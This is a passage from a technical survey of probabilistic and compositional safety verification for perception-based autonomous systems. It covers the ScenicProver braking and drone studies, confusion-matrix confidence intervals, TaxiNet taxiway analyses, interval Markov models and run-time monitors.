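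| Test time | Without supplier guarantees | With supplier guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27.87% | 49.12% |
| 15 minutes | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 1 hour | 90.49% | 93.10% |
| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

With the guarantees, 15 minutes of testing gives a higher bound than 8 hours without them.

In 8 hours the tool obtained 5,519 usable scenes. It simulated 3,643 of them, of which 197 failed, and counted the 1,876 it did not simulate as successes. This gives a success rate of 96.43 per cent, with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 95.59 per cent. Subtracting 1 percentage point to allow for the brakes gives the final figure of 94.59 per cent.

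### What the braking result depends on

The paper describes the weaker analysis as a test of the car as a single unit, but its appendix shows that this analysis also works by parts. It tests only the distance estimate, then adds the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes. A run fails this test if the estimate is ever wrong by more than 0.1 metres, even if the car never comes close to the one in front. A test of the whole car would count a run as a failure only if the distance shrank to 5 metres or less. If none of about 3,600 runs failed that test, the bound would be 99.8 per cent, well above both published figures. The study therefore shows that supplier guarantees improve a contract argument, but not that the argument is better than testing the whole car.

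The benefit of 3.04 percentage points depends entirely on trusting the suppliers. We calculate from the published counts that about 0.5 points come from a smaller allowance for chance, because the tool counts more scenes. The other 2.5 points come from a higher success rate, 96.43 per cent instead of 93.88 per cent.

That second part should not be there. If the simulated sensors met their guarantees, both analyses would estimate the same success rate, and the one with more scenes would just be more precise. All the failures would occur outside the guaranteed conditions, so tests restricted to scenes outside those conditions should fail about one and a half times as often as unrestricted tests. In the unrestricted tests, 220 of 3,594 runs failed (6.1 per cent), so the restricted tests should have had a failure rate of about 9 per cent. Their actual rate was 5.4 per cent, and chance is very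 unlikely to produce such a large difference.

The simplest explanation is that the simulated sensors exceed the 0.1-metre limit in roughly 7 or 8 per cent of runs even in the conditions where the suppliers guarantee that limit. The tool would then be counting some scenes as successes that would have failed in simulation. Some other difference between the two sets of runs could also be responsible. A team can easily check whether the simulated sensors exceed the limit by simulating a few hundred scenes from the guaranteed conditions.

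The advantage disappears if the guarantee fails in about 9 per cent of the runs it covers. Even a low error rate per reading can lead to that many failures, because the contract requires every reading in a run to be accurate. Suppose errors are independent and a supplier promises that 99.9 per cent of readings are within the limit. A run of 100 readings then has a 9.5 per cent chance of including at least one outside the limit. A team has to know whether a supplier's figure applies to single readings or to whole runs before entering it as an assumption.

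### The inspection drone

In the second case study, a drone has to stay more than 1 metre from a wall and from the floor. It estimates its position by satellite and by visual-inertial odometry, which tracks movement with a camera and motion sensors. The study assumes that the satellite position is accurate to 0.3 metres with good reception, and that the odometry is equally accurate in horizontal winds of up to 6 m/s. With poor reception, the satellite error can reach 1.5 metres.

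The drone uses the smaller of its two estimates of the distance to each surface. A controller limits its approach speed, and this limit falls as the drone gets closer, reaching zero at an estimated distance of 3.2 metres. Lean proofs cover the distance calculation and the controllers. The drone's response to commands is another assumption, made only for moderate winds. The drone is proved safe in the conditions that all these ratings cover, and the tool simulates the remaining conditions.

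Both case studies used about 8 hours of testing per analysis:

| Study | Supplier guarantees | Scenes counted | Scenes simulated | Failures | Lower bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Not used | 3,594 | 3,594 | 220 | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Braking | Used | 5,519 | 3,643 | 197 | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | Not used | 1,752 | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.9% |
| Drone | Used | 3,718 | 1,738 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.9% |

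This comparison is fairer, because the analysis without guarantees tests the complete drone. With guarantees, the highest failure probability consistent with the tests falls from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent. No run failed in either analysis, so this gain comes entirely from the 1,980 scenes that the tool counted without simulating them.

Testing the complete drone for about 17 hours would give the same bound without trusting any supplier, provided that no run failed. The guarantees therefore save about 9 hours of computing for this drone. They also have to be much more reliable than in the braking study. If they failed in just 0.4 per cent of the scenes they cover, this advantage would disappear. A team that wants a higher bound has more reason to account for the chance that a supplier's guarantee fails.

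### A requirement on an uncertainty measure

ScenicProver starts from user-written contracts. When a module is a neural network, it may be hard to know what its contract should require, especially if the network also outputs a measure of its uncertainty. For example, a predictor might attach a value between 0 and 1 to each forecast of another car's path. How good that value has to be depends on how the planner uses it.

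Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, derive a requirement on such a measure from a requirement on the whole system. They describe this as a quotient problem, like the one that Pacti solved for the crosswalk detector. The system requirement is that the cost C of the car's final plan should rarely exceed a limit c:

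P(C > c) < α

They then divide the possible situations into groups. Let z be the type of scene, such as whether another car is near or far, and let l summarise the predictor's error together with its reported uncertainty. The law of total probability turns the requirement into

Σ P(C > c | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z) < α, summed over all l and z

The first factor is the probability that the modules after the predictor produce a costly plan in that group. The last factor is how often each type of scene occurs. Once a team has measured both, the inequality restricts only P(l | z), which describes the predictor.

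A made-up example with a single type of scene shows how this works. Suppose the planner exceeds the cost limit with these probabilities:

| Forecast | Low uncertainty reported | High uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Suppose α is 0.05 and one forecast in ten is poor. If the predictor never reports high uncertainty for an accurate forecast, it must report it for more than 23 per cent of the poor ones. If it instead reports high uncertainty for a third of the accurate forecasts, the required share rises to 40 per cent, and the planner is needlessly cautious more often.

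The inequality is linear in the predictor's probabilities, so Pacti can handle it. It also avoids a weakness of the crosswalk contract, which restricted only the detection rate and not the kinds of error the detector made. Here, each kind of error can have its own group, as long as the designer thinks to include it.

### Results for driving and for runways

Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to a driving system with a path predictor, a planner and a controller, using 12,452 data points from nuScenes. They kept each forecast fixed, set the uncertainty to a series of values from 0 to 1, and ran the planner and controller at each value. They then counted the high-cost plans to get the probabilities for the inequality. Each uncertainty value took about 15 minutes on a graphics processor.

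One planner keeps a greater distance from the other car when uncertainty is high. Higher uncertainty leads to fewer high-cost plans if the cost measures only safety, defined as distance from other road users, but to more if it also includes lane-keeping and progress towards the goal. A safety requirement therefore allows the predictor to output high uncertainty often, while a requirement on overall driving quality does not. The safety requirement alone could even favour a predictor that always outputs the maximum uncertainty, although a constant value contains no information.

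A second planner responds to uncertainty by giving more weight to staying in its lane. It generally did best at an uncertainty of about 0.5 and worse at both extremes, so the requirement derived for it favours moderate uncertainty.

The other system warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A detector finds possible vehicles in camera images and gives each one a confidence score, and a tracker uses the scores to estimate whether the vehicle exists. The researchers summarised the detector by its calibration error, which measures how far its confidence scores differ from the share of detections that are correct. They compared three trackers on 12 landing scenarios. Serious errors increased most sharply with worsening calibration in the simplest tracker, which uses only the current score. The other two, which combine recent scores, were less affected. A team with a badly calibrated detector can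 therefore improve either the detector or the tracker.

In a separate analysis, Deglurkar and colleagues tested how well complete systems handle disturbed inputs. Taking uncertainty into account did not always help. A tracker that ignored the confidence scores kept its average rate of missed vehicles below the chosen limit over 93 per cent of the tested range of image brightness. The best tracker that used the scores did so over 82 per cent of the range, although it missed slightly fewer vehicles in unaltered images.

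These requirements are approximate because the probabilities come from counting, with no allowance for sampling error, and there are only 12 landing scenarios. The method also treats each plan separately, so it doesn't capture how the car's movement changes the predictor's next inputs.

### After a module is retrained

Teams retrain neural networks often, and Vin and colleagues note that even a small change can invalidate every earlier test of a system that a team has tested only as a whole. With contracts, they argue, the team has to repeat only the work on the components that changed. If the camera network in the braking study is retrained, the existing evidence fares as follows:

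| Evidence | After retraining the camera network |
|---|---|
| Radar and laser guarantees | Still valid |
| Proofs for the median filter and the controller | Still valid |
| Proofs that combine the contracts | Still valid if the contracts stay the same |
| Assumption about the brakes | Still valid if the car brakes in similar situations |
| Simulation tests of the distance estimate | Must be repeated |

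The team keeps its proofs but has to repeat every test, because the last row contains all 8 hours of simulation. In the drone study, the simulated runs test the complete drone, so a change to any component means repeating all of them.

Changing one module can invalidate the test results for another. The rule p₁ + p₂ − 1 requires both probabilities to refer to the same distribution of runs, and a new module can change how the whole car drives. Suppose a new controller keeps a greater distance from other cars. If the detector recognises fewer objects at long range, as PointPillars did, its old test results would be too optimistic for the new controller. A proof that covers every possible run would still hold.

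The method of Deglurkar and colleagues reduces retesting after retraining in a different way. If a team retrains the path predictor, it can keep the measured behaviour of the planner and controller in the inequality. The team runs the new predictor on its dataset, counts how often each combination of error and uncertainty occurs, and checks the sum, without running the planner again. This is valid only if forecasts in the same group have the same effect as before. A new predictor might have the same average error but tend to place other cars too far away instead of too close, which the planner would handle differently. The runway results are harder to reuse, because the researchers measured each tracker's behaviour on the output of the existing detector.

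Pomalapally and colleagues divided the problem by road section instead of by module. They simulated a complete car 1,000 times on each of four sections: a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. They then used the stored runs to estimate the car's behaviour on seven longer routes built from these sections. A car leaving a roundabout enters the next section at a different speed and angle from one that starts there, so the method gives more weight to stored runs whose starting state resembles the car's state at the end of the previous section.

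For a requirement that the car not stay slow for more than three steps, the estimates differed from direct tests of the routes by at most 5.4 percentage points. The largest gap for any requirement was 11.6 points. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to a poor match between the end of one section and the start of the next.

A team can still use stored runs of this kind when it adds a new route made of familiar sections, but retraining any module makes them all outdated, because every run involves the complete car. ScenicProver's proofs, by contrast, remain valid when other modules change, but the team must repeat the simulation tests when the distribution of traffic scenes changes, even if the car has not.

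## Errors in the estimated probabilities

Every satisfaction probability so far depends on rates measured on test data. These rates can be misleading if the test set was too small, if errors in successive frames are correlated, or if conditions on the road differ from those in the test.

### Confidence intervals on a confusion matrix

Suppose a detector recognises 90 of 100 pedestrians in a test. The measured detection rate is 0.9, but the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.824 to 0.951. If a car stops when the detector recognises a pedestrian in at least two of three independent frames, the corresponding interval for its probability of stopping is 0.918 to 0.993. The car could therefore fail to stop as often as once in 12 approaches or as rarely as once in 140. If the detector instead recognises 900 of 1,000 pedestrians, the interval for the detection rate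 narrows to 0.880 to 0.918, and the interval for the probability of stopping narrows to 0.960 to 0.981.

This calculation is easy because only one rate is uncertain and a higher rate always helps. A confusion matrix contains many uncertain rates, and some matter more than others. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues, 2023) deals with this problem for an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer aircraft along taxiways. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, estimates from each image the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line, and a controller steers accordingly. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

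The researchers divided the plane's position into five bands and its heading into three, and sorted TaxiNet's estimates into the same bands. They then built a Markov chain in much the same way as for the crosswalk car. The error rates come from 11,108 images that Boeing supplied. Position and heading have separate confusion matrices, so the model treats their errors as independent, although a single dark image could cause both.

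The next table shows three entries of the heading matrix. The intervals are calculated here from the published counts, at 95 per cent confidence.

| True heading | Estimated heading | Images | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 4,748 of 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.664–0.686 |
| Turned to one side | Straight | 91 of 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.035–0.053 |
| Turned to one side | Turned to the other side | 0 of 2,101 | 0 | 0–0.0018 |

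The first rate is known to within 2 per cent of its value, but the second only to within about 20 per cent. Rare errors are the hardest to measure precisely, and they often determine whether a system is safe. The measured rate in the last row is zero, so this error can never occur in a chain built from the measured rates, although the data would also fit a network that makes it once in 600 images.

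Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to carry this uncertainty through to the final result. FACT takes the requirement, a confidence level, the counts behind each measured rate, and a Markov chain with unknowns in place of those rates. It returns a confidence interval for the probability that the requirement holds. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* describes this as an extension of the crosswalk method, which used the measured rates without intervals.

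The intervals are valid only if the test images are independent samples from the conditions in which the system will operate. The TaxiNet paper states this assumption. The nuScenes counts for PointPillars would probably violate it, because the same pedestrian can appear in many samples of a 20-second scene. If the 2,907 pedestrians within 10 metres are treated as independent, the detection rate is 0.64 with a margin of error of about 0.02. If each pedestrian appeared in five samples and the detector gave the same result every time, there would be only about 580 independent observations, and the margin would be about 0.04. The earlier YOLOv3 test had only 152 pedestrians in this band, so even if they were all independent, the interval around its detection rate of 0.20 would be 0.14 to 0.28.

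### A guard that rejects doubtful images

The TaxiNet study also tested a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The researchers used a tool called Prophecy to find rules about the values of neurons inside the network. One rule might be that the network tends to be wrong when one neuron is at zero and another is above zero. If an image matches such a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, it aborts, for instance by handing control to the pilot.

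The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1 per cent), so each new image in the Markov chain passes with probability 0.821. Estimates for passing images come from new confusion matrices that count only those images. According to Păsăreanu's slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the guard improved the network's performance, which made the whole system safer.

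The improvement comes with aborts, which the two safety requirements do not count as failures. They count only leaving the taxiway or turning too far. Suppose the system aborts after three rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, this happens with probability 0.006 at each step, and with probability 0.11 over 20 steps. A stricter guard could make the plane look safer just by handing over to the pilot more often, so an engineer should also compute the probability of an abort.

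Aborts could be even more common in practice, because every new image in the model has the same chance of passing the guard. If the guard rejects an image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next one too.

### How many tests a safety target needs

The strictest targets are out of reach of ordinary test sets. If a system fails with probability p in each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, a team needs enough failure-free tests to bring this down to 0.05:

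(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion |

The last two rows are the targets from the crosswalk chapter. If one approach to a crosswalk takes 10 seconds, 3 million approaches take almost a year of continuous driving, and 3 billion take about 950 years. A simulator can run many approaches in parallel, but the result then applies to the simulated car rather than the real one. A single failure raises the number of tests needed from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

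Even if PointPillars had found all 2,907 nearby pedestrians, the test would have shown only that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000. Exact computation on a Markov chain does not remove this limit. For the car with a maximum speed of 1, the failure probability equals the detector's error rate, so the team has to measure the error rate as precisely as it needs to know the failure probability.

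A design that tolerates errors can need far less data. The car that requires two recognitions out of three fails with probability 3q² − 2q³, where q is the probability of missing the pedestrian in one frame. To keep this below 10⁻⁶, q must be below about 0.00058, which a team can show with about 5,200 error-free images instead of 3 million. This reduction depends entirely on the three frames being independent. If a miss in one frame means a miss in all three, the team again needs 3 million images.

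### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

A confusion matrix does not show how errors cluster within a run. With a detection rate of 0.9 in every frame, the two-of-three car can have any of these probabilities of stopping:

| How errors in the three frames are related | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| No run contains more than one error | 1.000 |
| Errors are independent | 0.972 |
| All three frames give the same result | 0.900 |
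| Every run with errors contains exactly two | 0.850 |

All four detectors have the same confusion matrix. The last row is the worst possible case. Runs have 0.3 errors on average, and a run can fail only if it has at least two, so at most 15 per cent of runs can fail. Someone who knows only the matrix can therefore guarantee a success probability of 0.85, not 0.972.

Fully repeated errors are more realistic than the case in the last row, because a pedestrian in dark clothing or half hidden by a parked van is just as hard to see a tenth of a second later. Repetition matters most for good detectors. At a detection rate of 0.999, the car fails about 3 times in a million if errors are independent and 1,000 times in a million if they always repeat. If all three frames share one result in only 1 per cent of approaches and are independent in the rest, the car still fails about 13 times in a million,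 more than four times the figure for independent errors.

Assuming independence can also make a system look worse than it is. If the car with no room to spare needs ten correct reports in a row, it stops with probability 0.35 when errors are independent and 0.9 when they are fully correlated. An engineer needs to know how many errors the controller tolerates to tell whether the assumption is conservative.

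One remedy is to have each state of the Markov chain record whether the detector recognised the pedestrian in the previous frame. The team then measures two detection rates, one after a recognition and one after a miss. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.9, but the rate after a miss is only 0.5. The rate after a recognition must then be 0.944, and the two-of-three car stops with probability 0.922. The new chain has up to twice as many states, but a model checker handles it as easily as the original. The new rates are harder to measure, because they require labelled sequences and only a tenth of the frames follow a miss.

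The published models mostly leave out the effects of tracking. The TaxiNet chain and the crosswalk model both draw a new estimate at every step without regard to the previous one, so they include neither the benefit of tracking when errors are isolated nor the harm when errors repeat.

Probabilistic triples avoid the problem because their assumptions can describe whole runs. But a team needs many independent runs to test such an assumption, whereas it can count every frame as a sample when estimating a confusion matrix.

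### A separate model for each condition

Many errors repeat because their cause, such as poor light, persists. Watson and colleagues model this by giving each condition its own confusion matrix. They split Boeing's taxiway images into bright and dark sets and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones.

The kind of error also differed between bright and dark images. When the plane was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network was right in 964 bright images and wrongly classified the plane as turned to one particular side in 44. In dark images, it was right in 499 and made the same mistake in 621. A matrix that pools all the images therefore combines fairly reliable predictions from bright images with strongly biased ones from dark images.

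A scenario in this method is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, for example 20 steps in the dark. The method has two stages:

1. For each scenario and each starting state, the model checker PRISM computes the probability of failure during the scenario and the probability of ending in each of the other states.
2. To analyse a sequence of scenarios, the program uses the end of one as the start of the next, which takes only a matrix multiplication.

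An example from the paper has two safe states. A scenario fails with probability 0.2 if it starts in the first state and 0.1 if it starts in the second. If both starts are equally likely, the first run fails with probability 0.15, ends in the first state with probability 0.40, and ends in the second with probability 0.45. A second run adds 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.125 to the probability of failure, for a total of 0.275 over both runs.

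The program needs to run the first stage only once. For TaxiNet, this took about 80 seconds, and analysing any sequence afterwards was quick. PRISM alone took 482 seconds to analyse one sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

For TaxiNet, the researchers computed the probability that the plane goes too far from the centre line or turns too far in two 20-step scenarios. The start conditions in the table hold with probability at least 0.9. Otherwise the plane may start anywhere, and the figures are for the worst case.

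| Light | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre | Starts far to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Drawn again at every step | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The last row gives the result of an analysis with pooled images. Its failure probability of 0.307 applies to a taxiway where the light changes at random from one step to the next. In constant light, the probability is 0.030 on the bright taxiway and 0.551 on the dark one. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might reject the system altogether, although it may be usable in good light.

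Even the 0.030 is mostly due to bad starts. The last column implies that, in bright light, some start leads to failure with probability at least 0.215. If a tenth of all runs begin there, they contribute at least 0.0215 of the 0.030, so a plane that actually starts centred and straight fails with a probability of about 0.01 or less.

Given a limit on the failure probability, the analysis can also work backwards to find all the starting conditions that keep the system within that limit. These conditions play the same role as the assumption in a contract, with the limit as the guarantee.

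### When the order of conditions is unknown

An operator often cannot predict which conditions will follow each other. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a rule about any condition φ on the probabilities of the possible starting states. Suppose that, whenever φ holds at the start of a scenario, the scenario fails with probability at most ε, and φ holds again at the end if the system has not failed. If this is true of every scenario on a list, any k scenarios from the list, in any order, fail with probability at most

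1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In the example with two states, φ could be that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst start then has probability 0.7 in the first state and 0.3 in the second, so ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper gives 0.15, which is too low for this start.)

For TaxiNet in constant bright light, the rule holds with ε = 0.01, which gives a useful bound of 0.096 on the probability of failure over ten scenarios. If bright and dark scenarios can alternate freely, the smallest reported ε is 0.306, and the bound is still valid but too high to be useful, reaching 0.84 after only five scenarios.

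The second test case was a simulated model race car that senses the track with a laser scanner. Here the conditions are left turns, right turns and straight segments. A car that usually starts in the middle of the track and facing forwards fails with the following worst-case probabilities:

| Track segments | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Four straights | 0.00 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 |
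| Four left turns | 0.338 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 |

The last track has only one left turn but is more dangerous than four left turns in a row, probably because the car reaches that turn in a bad position. When the car usually starts on the right-hand side of the track, it fails on four left turns with probability 0.804. A team that tested each type of segment only from a good starting position would miss this danger.

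For tracks made of right turns and straights in any order, the rule gives ε = 0.13. The bound over four segments is therefore 0.43, far above the 0.069 for four right turns from a good start. Allowing left turns raises ε to 0.74.

Watson and colleagues advise treating the high failure probabilities skeptically because the models are coarse. The method also requires someone to list the conditions in advance, and it treats the measured rates for each condition as exact. Splitting the images by condition worsens the shortage of data, since each matrix has only some of the images. A team that wants to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 error-free images in bright light and another 3,000 in the dark.

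### Intervals in place of single probabilities

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine confidence intervals with a test of whether a new environment still fits the model. Their model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each step has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. They build it from data as follows:

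1. Divide the possible states, such as positions and speeds, into small tiles.
2. Place the system in each tile many times and record what the perception module estimates.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile.
4. Work out which tiles the system can reach in one step, given its true tile and the estimate. If there are several, leave the choice open.

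A model checker then computes the worst-case satisfaction probability over all probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1, and over all ways of making the choices the model leaves open. The result is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

Suppose the two-step car from the crosswalk example receives the report "pedestrian" with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and "object" and "empty" each with a probability between 0 and 0.10. In the first step, only "empty" is harmful, so the checker sets its probability to 0.10. In the second step, only "pedestrian" is safe, so the checker sets its probability to 0.85. The car therefore stops with probability at least 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. With the middle values of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the result would be 0.855.

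The checker can use a different probability from the interval at each step, so the bound also covers errors that depend slightly on earlier ones. For example, it still holds if a miss lowers the next detection rate from 0.90 to 0.85. It does not cover misses that always repeat, because the detection rate after a miss would then be 0, far outside the interval.

### Checking whether a new environment fits

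The intervals describe the environment in which the team collected its data. Before using the system in a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect data there and compute how likely it is that the new environment's probabilities lie within the old intervals. They start with a uniform prior, update it with the new counts, draw many sets of probabilities from the posterior, and record the fraction of sets that lie within the intervals.

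The detector that recognised 90 of 100 pedestrians has an original interval of 0.824–0.951 for its detection rate. If it recognises 45 of 50 pedestrians in a new city, the belief that its detection rate there lies in this interval is about 0.87. If it recognises only 35 of 50, the belief is about 0.01.

The resulting guarantees contain one probability inside another. For the original environment, the guarantee is that, with 95 per cent confidence in the data, a run is safe with probability at least p. For a new environment, we believe with probability c that it fits the model, and if it does, a run is safe with probability at least p. In the new city, the two-of-three car would have c = 0.87 and p = 0.918.

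Keeping p and c separate helps the team decide what to do. If p is too low, the team has to improve the system or collect more data to narrow the intervals. If c is too low, the team has to collect more data from the new environment or build a new model for it.

Requiring higher confidence in the intervals estimated from the original data makes them wider. Wider intervals let the model cover more environments, but they also let the checker choose more harmful probabilities, which lowers the guaranteed safety.

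### Results for the waypoint and the mountain car

In the first case study, a simulated agent moves from one corner of a 12-by-12 area towards a waypoint at (10, 10). It has to get within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting the barriers behind the waypoint. The agent has access to its own position but only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each.

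At 95 per cent confidence, the agent succeeds from the corner with probability at least 0.69. From (7.5, 7.5), much closer to the waypoint, the lower bound is 0.84. The agent succeeded every time in simulation with the noise unchanged, so the bounds are cautious. One reason is that the real system makes only about a fifth of the moves the model allows.

The guaranteed probability of success depends heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate comparison, it was 0.04 with tiles 1 unit wide, 0.70 with tiles 0.75 units wide and 0.9998 with tiles 0.5 units wide. The last figure is higher than any of the bounds above, which also used tiles of 0.5, so the comparison must have used a different start or noise level. A low bound can therefore result from a model that is too coarse, even if the system is safe.

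To test the check on new environments, the researchers shifted the estimates of the waypoint's position by a constant amount:

| Environment | Success rate in simulation | Belief that it fits the model |
|---|---|---|
| No shift, four datasets | 1.00 | 0.65–0.78 |
| Shift of 2.45 | 0.505 | 0.00 |
| Shift of 2.60 | 0.263 | 0.00 |
| Shift of 3.00 | 0.025 | 0.00 |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but this was an easy test. The researchers left out all shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not clearly classify those environments as inside or outside the model. At a shift of 2.45, about half of all runs fail, which a team would notice without statistics. The results do not show how the belief changes when an environment differs only slightly from the model.

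The second case study uses the mountain car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model has 1,008 tiles with 100 images each. The car must reach the top, at position 0.45, within 200 steps.

Peper and colleagues report a guaranteed probability of 0.9991 from two states. In one, the car is at position 0.2 and moving at 0.07 per step, the highest speed in the model. In the other, it is at 0.3 and moving at 0.06 per step. At these speeds the car is only three or four steps from the top, so the guarantee covers the end of the climb but not the difficult part, where the car has to build up speed.

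### How far the nested guarantee holds

The proof of the guarantee requires all the intervals in the model to be right at the same time. With many intervals, some will be wrong by chance unless each has a much higher confidence than 95 per cent. The published algorithm corrects for the number of possible estimates (11 for the mountain car) but not for the number of tiles, so it ensures 95 per cent confidence only for each tile separately. Ensuring it for all 1,008 tiles together by the same method would require intervals roughly 60 per cent wider, which would lower the guaranteed safety.

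A similar problem affects the belief that a new environment fits. The program computes a belief for each tile, and the researchers report the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But a median of 0.78 means that half of the tiles have a belief of 0.78 or less, while the guarantee needs every tile to fit. The paper's theorem applies to a stricter measure than the median, so 0.78 can be used to compare environments but not as the probability c in the nested guarantee.

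Both corrections would require more data, and the method already needs a lot. Building the waypoint model took about 115,000 estimates and the mountain-car model about 101,000 images, although each system has only two state variables. Adding a third variable with 20 divisions would raise the mountain car's total to about 2 million images. Peper and colleagues say the main limitation is scale. They suggest using small tiles only where they matter, or replacing the separate intervals with a statistical model that shares data between neighbouring tiles.

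## How absolute guarantees differ

The guarantees in the previous section depend on measured error rates, which may be wrong for the road where the car drives. An absolute guarantee does not use error rates, because the engineer proves that every run allowed by the assumptions is safe, including runs that almost never happen.

### All allowed runs or a measured share of runs

A car that stops when its detector recognises a pedestrian in at least two of three frames will stop in 97.2 per cent of runs, if the detection rate is 0.9 per frame and errors are independent. An absolute analysis ignores the detection rate and checks whether the car stops in every possible run. If the detector may report anything, it can miss the pedestrian in two frames, and the car fails the test because it drives on in that run.

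To prove that the car always stops, the engineer has to assume a limit on the detector's errors. If at most one of the three frames is wrong, at least two are right, and the car stops. This proof needs no test data and doesn't require errors to be independent.

The two kinds of result can be joined. If every run that satisfies an assumption A is safe, then

P(safe) ≥ P(A)

The assumption "at most one wrong frame" has probability P(A) = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. This is also the car's exact probability of stopping, because the car stops in exactly the runs that satisfy the assumption. A stricter assumption also gives a valid proof, but guarantees a lower probability of stopping. For example, the car always stops if the first two frames are right, which happens with probability 0.81.

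Separating the proof from the probability is useful when conditions change. If fog makes the detector worse, the team has to estimate P(A) again, but the proof still holds.

### Deriving conditions on a network's output

The condition that the detector must meet is obvious for the three-frame car. For larger systems, researchers have looked for ways to derive it automatically.

An early proposal put contracts on the network's inputs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, searched for regions around known inputs in which a network provably always gives the same answer. They found 177 regions for a drone collision-avoidance network, but for 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. That network has five inputs, whereas a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million. A proof about small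 regions around training images covers few of the images a camera will take.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues place conditions only on the network's outputs. They remove the camera and the network from the system and ask which sequences of estimates would keep the rest safe. Their example is TaxiNet, the taxiing network from the previous section, with the same two safety requirements.

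They divide the aircraft's position into left, centre and right, and its heading into left, straight and right, so the network has nine possible outputs. The method then has four steps:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft as a finite automaton in which every violation leads to an error state. Any of the nine estimates may arrive at any step, however wrong it is.
2. Choose what an observer can see, such as the estimates alone, and hide everything else.
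3. Group the states that the observer can't tell apart. If any state in a group is an error, treat the whole group as one.
4. Delete the error state and all steps that lead to it.

What remains is the weakest assumption for that observer, which permits exactly those sequences of estimates that are certain to keep the aircraft safe.

Many wrong estimates do no harm because the controller turns the nine estimates into three commands. The next table lists the seven situations the aircraft can reach from a centred, straight start. The last two columns are calculated here from the error rates in the paper's appendix, which treat position and heading errors as independent.

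| True position and heading | Safe commands | Both estimates right | Resulting command safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any | 65% | 100% |
| Centre, pointing left | straight, right | 92% | 99.8% |
| Centre, pointing right | straight, left | 50% | 90% |
| Left, straight | straight, right | 22% | 99% |
| Left, pointing left | right | 31% | 97% |
| Right, straight | straight, left | 41% | 88% |
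| Right, pointing right | left | 31% | 74% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to safety here. TaxiNet gets both values right equally often in the two outermost situations, but it produces an unsafe command in 3 per cent of cases on the left and 26 per cent on the right. To make the system safer, a developer should collect more images of aircraft that are on the right and pointing right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues extract requirements of this kind automatically. For example, when an aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network must return "right, pointing right", "right, straight" or "centre, pointing right", all of which make the controller turn left. A tester can check this requirement on single labelled images. The researchers also suggest training the network to give any acceptable estimate, not only the exact one, but leave that to future work.

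### A monitor for TaxiNet

Proving that TaxiNet always satisfies the assumption is infeasible, because nobody has an exact model of the camera and everything it may capture. The researchers therefore use the assumption as a run-time monitor. The monitor follows the sequence of estimates and aborts the run, for example by stopping the aircraft, as soon as an estimate breaks the assumption. Using the model checker PRISM, the researchers confirmed that the aircraft model with the monitor never violates either requirement.

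The drawback is that some runs abort. Păsăreanu and colleagues used measured error rates to compute the probability of an abort within a given number of steps. For both versions of the network they tried, this probability approached 1 as runs got longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate version. With the rates behind the table above, about 8 per cent of runs abort within two steps and about half within ten. These figures are probably too high, because the model is so coarse that one mistaken turn takes the aircraft from the centre to an outer band.

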